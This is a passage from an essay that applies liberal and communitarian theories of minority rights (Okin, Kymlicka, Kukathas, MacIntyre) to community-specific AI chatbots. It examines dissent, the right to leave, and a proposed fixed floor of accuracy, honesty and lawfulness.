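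Okin also doubts that a group's usual representatives will mention such children. In *Susan Okin Responds*, a reply to her critics, she calls for independent discussions with the women, particularly young women, of any group whose spokesmen claim special rights. Older women may be less willing to criticise, since part of their standing comes from having brought up their daughters to accept the same role. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thinks this proposal "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'". Okin answers that she wants to hear from the feminists already in these groups.

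Her advice gives developers a reason to interview people privately. It seemed a serious fault that the moral graph's interviews left the Christian woman with nobody from her church to talk to, but a young woman who disagrees with her elders might be glad to be interviewed without them.

Okin's evidence comes largely from court cases, news reports and examples in other philosophers' work. These tend to feature families where something has gone badly wrong, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Parekh adds in *Varied Moral World* that some societies treat women as inferior when they are young and revere them when they are old, so "women" may be too broad a category to show who holds power.

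### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Will Kymlicka, a leading liberal defender of minority rights, distinguishes two kinds of claim a group can make. It may want protection against decisions by the larger society, or power to restrict its own members. He generally supports the first and opposes the second.

Kymlicka (1998) explains in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* why individual rights alone don't protect a minority. A government can encourage settlers to move into a minority's homeland until they outnumber it there, without violating anyone's civil or political rights. Canada's Sir John A. Macdonald hoped for this when he wrote of holding down the Métis until they were "swamped by the influx of settlers". A minority could protect itself by making newcomers wait several years before they vote in local elections. Kymlicka denies that wanting such a rule shows an unusually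 communal outlook, since Western countries limit immigration for the same reason.

Kymlicka's case against letting groups restrict their members follows from his reason for valuing cultures. As Okin explains it, he thinks a culture matters because it gives people meaningful choices about how to live. A group that punishes members for questioning its customs takes those choices away. But he allows exceptions. In an early book he accepted temporary restrictions where a culture was changing so fast that it might not survive, and he later argued that the state should not force conquered peoples to follow liberal principles internally.

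Kymlicka's distinction between protecting a community from outsiders and restricting its own members is helpful for AI, but a single rule can do both. Te Hiku Media's licence mainly keeps outside companies from exploiting Māori speech, but it also binds a Māori developer who thinks Te Hiku is too cautious. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, objects that Kymlicka rules out only intentional restrictions on members and gives too little weight to side effects, even predictable ones. A chatbot that retrieves only approved documents has a similar side effect. Its makers may only want to keep out errors, but a member who relies on it will seldom read the other side of an argument.

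In *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, Kymlicka says he thinks communitarians would mostly be mistaken to see minorities as natural allies. He cites polls in which national minorities such as the Québécois support liberal principles as much as the majority does. Groups like the Amish, who keep their distance from the modern world, are exceptions. A developer who assumes that every minority wants a more communal model would misrepresent most of them.

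### The right to leave

Kukathas thinks the state should not grant groups special rights or order them to reform. He holds that a group's authority over its members depends on their acquiescence, and that they must always be free to leave. He would have the state annul a forced marriage if the bride asks it to, but not intervene in communities to change how families arrange marriages.

He concedes to Okin that elites will usually dominate, that people often acquiesce because of how they were raised, and that families will bully their daughters. But he objects to her remedy, because the people who dominate a small group are also well placed to capture a larger authority, and officials have interests of their own. He cites the Australian governments that took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes, mostly with good intentions and with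 traumatic results. He also argues that dismissing women's stated wishes as mere conditioning denies them a voice in another way.

Theorists disagree about what makes someone free to leave. According to Kymlicka, Kukathas requires only a legal right to go. The philosopher Joseph Raz also requires that members know what life outside offers and have the skills to manage there. Okin goes further and wants the state to work against the sexist customs that make leaving so hard for women. In the later *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) accepts that the right depends on the group, the society outside it and the position of the person leaving.

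Zucker (2022) argues in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* that exit or state intervention is a false choice, because it ignores the state's part in making women vulnerable within their groups. A developer can similarly add to members' vulnerability if it appoints a council of elders to approve a community's model, because this gives the elders a power they did not have before.

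When dissenters leave a community, they also change the data used to train its model. Suppose 30 of a community's 100 members oppose one of its norms, and 20 of them leave. Support for the norm rises from 70% to 87.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. A model retrained on the remaining members would present the norm with more confidence, which would make it harder for the last 10 dissenters to stay.

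### Argument inside a tradition

A communitarian can reply that this debate treats dissent as foreign to a tradition. For MacIntyre, a tradition is an argument, so a member who thinks the elders have misread a text is taking part in it. The Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, records many opinions that the majority rejected, and scholars still study them. A model trained only on the winning rulings would capture less of the tradition than one also trained on the objections.

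Parekh gives the modern example of some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves to school, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show boys how they wanted to be treated. They were using a custom and changing it at the same time. He argues that most communities produce their own reformers through contact with the wider society, and that outsiders should help when those reformers ask. If outsiders constantly ridicule or threaten a community, its members are likely to unite in its defence. He would still insist on certain basic rights.

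This is a good answer to anyone who would record a tradition as a fixed list of rules, but a weaker one to Okin, because members can only join an argument if others let them. In her example, only men study the texts on which religious authority rests, so a woman who disagrees with a ruling lacks the training to challenge it on its own terms. A communitarian could call this a failure by the tradition's own standards, since scholars who never hear from half the members will miss some good objections. To agree, the scholars would first have to accept that women might have good objections.

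### A member who asks about leaving

Suppose a 19-year-old woman in a strict religious community asks the community's chatbot what would happen if she left. Her parents have arranged her marriage, she works in her uncle's shop, and she has never had a bank account.

A model trained on replies the community welcomes would probably urge a woman considering leaving to stay, since people who left no longer post there. A system that retrieves religious texts might accurately quote a passage on duty to parents but omit the members who refused a marriage and remained on good terms with their families.

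Kukathas would require at least that the chatbot not claim she is forbidden to leave. Raz would have it explain how people open a bank account, rent a room or finish school. Okin would say that someone taught since childhood that leaving is shameful may need more than information. A follower of MacIntyre would want the chatbot to give the community's reasons for staying and to mention members who opposed arranged marriages from within. That could matter a lot, because she may want to refuse this marriage without losing her family or her faith. A general-purpose chatbot that treated the question as a private lifestyle choice could overlook that possibility as easily as a strict religious chatbot could.

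These demands are mostly compatible. The chatbot can argue for staying if it makes clear whose argument it is giving, tells her the truth about her legal rights and offers a contact outside her family's control. The community might object that it did not build a chatbot to help its children leave. That objection is reasonable if she can easily ask another chatbot, but much less so if her phone blocks all the others.

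If the elders run the service, they may also be able to read her question, whatever the model's values. She would then be safer with a chatbot that knew nothing about her religion but kept her messages private.

### Norms that harm people

A right to leave a community gives its members some protection, but it gives none to outsiders harmed by the community's norms. For example, if those norms favor relatives and an official gives a job to his cousin, the right to leave doesn't help a rejected applicant from outside the community.

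*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) presents evidence that harmful norms are common. It cites estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. In one survey, most respondents in several Muslim-majority countries supported penalties that include death for leaving Islam. The paper also includes evidence from wealthy countries, citing a finding that 68% of Europeans say bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

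Some of these figures describe behaviour rather than values. A person who says that bribery works may hate it, and the gap between 80% and 30% suggests that many parents hit children without thinking it necessary. A method that asks people what they approve of would avoid part of this problem, unlike density-guided training, which learns from what they do. The figures on apostasy are harder to discount, and the attitudes they record could endanger the life of the young woman in the example.

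### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers should set a floor that no community can lower. It has four parts: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They arrange these as a problem of constrained optimisation. For a possible answer *y*, the model should find

$$\max_y \; \text{competence}(y) \quad \text{subject to } y \text{ being accurate, honest and lawful}$$

A large gain in competence therefore can't justify even a small lie. For example, the model may draft a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. If no useful answer meets all three constraints, the model can always refuse.

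Above the floor, they allow two kinds of adaptation. A model can change its language, formality and assumptions about holidays or diet. It can also change its advice on questions where populations reasonably differ, such as how much weight to give family in a career decision. The community's chatbot could therefore speak to the young woman in her dialect and take her parents' wishes seriously, but it could not falsely tell her that the law forbids her to leave.

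Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the affected people to negotiate standards. Kazeev and Phan reject this remedy too, arguing that if some parties hold values that violate the floor, the group may end up approving those values.

The floor would rule out many lies and bribes, but it would rule out less than Kazeev and Phan claim. They say that their commitments stop an AI system from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence. But their own test leaves a value open to adaptation if no external benchmark shows which side is correct and both sides are compatible with the floor. They also say that gender roles have no such benchmark. A model could therefore teach girls that their place is in the home, as long as it did not lie or break the law.

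Requiring lawfulness would not be enough to protect the young woman. Parents may legally hit their children at home in over 130 jurisdictions, according to the same paper. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law mainly as predictable and impartial enforcement, and a court could meet that standard while punishing apostasy. They deny that lawfulness means obeying every statute, but the unjust laws they discuss in detail are those that control what a model may say. To protect her, the floor would need something like a right to leave one's religion, which is a moral commitment rather than a benchmark.

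### Who sets the floor?

Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition. They argue that each part can still be checked against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, competence against the results of the advice, and honesty against the model's own probabilities. That is a fair defence of accuracy and honesty. Communities disagree about when a lie is excusable, but few would want a chatbot that deceives them.

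It works less well for competence, because people have to decide which results count. Kazeev and Phan usually settle this by the user's goal, so if the young woman wants to leave, competent advice helps her leave. Her parents would say the question concerns the whole family. Siding with her may well be right, but calling it competence hides a liberal judgement about whose goals matter.

MacIntyre thinks all standards of reasoning belong to a tradition, so he would not object to the floor merely for that. He would object if its tradition exempted itself from argument. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons, and that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it, but they do not specify who would rule on a challenge. They say no new institution is necessary because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the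 floor in practice. The people who run these are mostly technical specialists, who have local tastes of their own. The paper, for example, jokingly exempts units of measurement from cultural adaptation because imperial units offend "science and common sense".

Kymlicka's view of human rights suggests a better way to judge the charge of parochialism. He argues that when relations between groups are unjust, a stronger group can use universal standards to worsen the injustice, but that when relations are fair, ignoring those standards leaves the weak unprotected from powerful people in their own communities. He expects more agreement about the principles than about which institutions should enforce them. A community might accept a rule against deceiving its members if it came from a body on which the community has a vote, but resent the same rule if it came from a foreign company.

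Bhabha also warns against assuming that liberal values are foreign to minorities, since many postcolonial peoples have long argued over them. A community's dissenters may be the people who most want guaranteed minimum protections.

### Participation without power

Inviting communities to help write the floor may not solve the problem, because participation can make a project look legitimate without giving participants any control over it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) raise this concern in *Power to the People?*. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) call the practice "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power.

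The large companies have recently relied mostly on consultation. OpenAI's 2025 survey and Anthropic's 2026 meetings with religious scholars both left the decisions to the company. Neither company gave participants a way to stop a release or require a published reply to their objections. Consultation can still improve a model, but a company that can ignore everything it hears should not present the result as a community's decision.

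Te Hiku Media has more power than any of these participants, because it can refuse to hand over its recordings. A developer could give other communities a similar veto over models presented as representing them. In practice, though, a council, a bishop or a broadcaster would hold the veto, and Okin's question about spokesmen would apply to them. A veto that protects a religious community from a careless company could also let the community's leaders block an answer that tells a young woman how to leave. The developer would have to give members a way to complain without going through the leaders, and keep complainants' names from those leaders.
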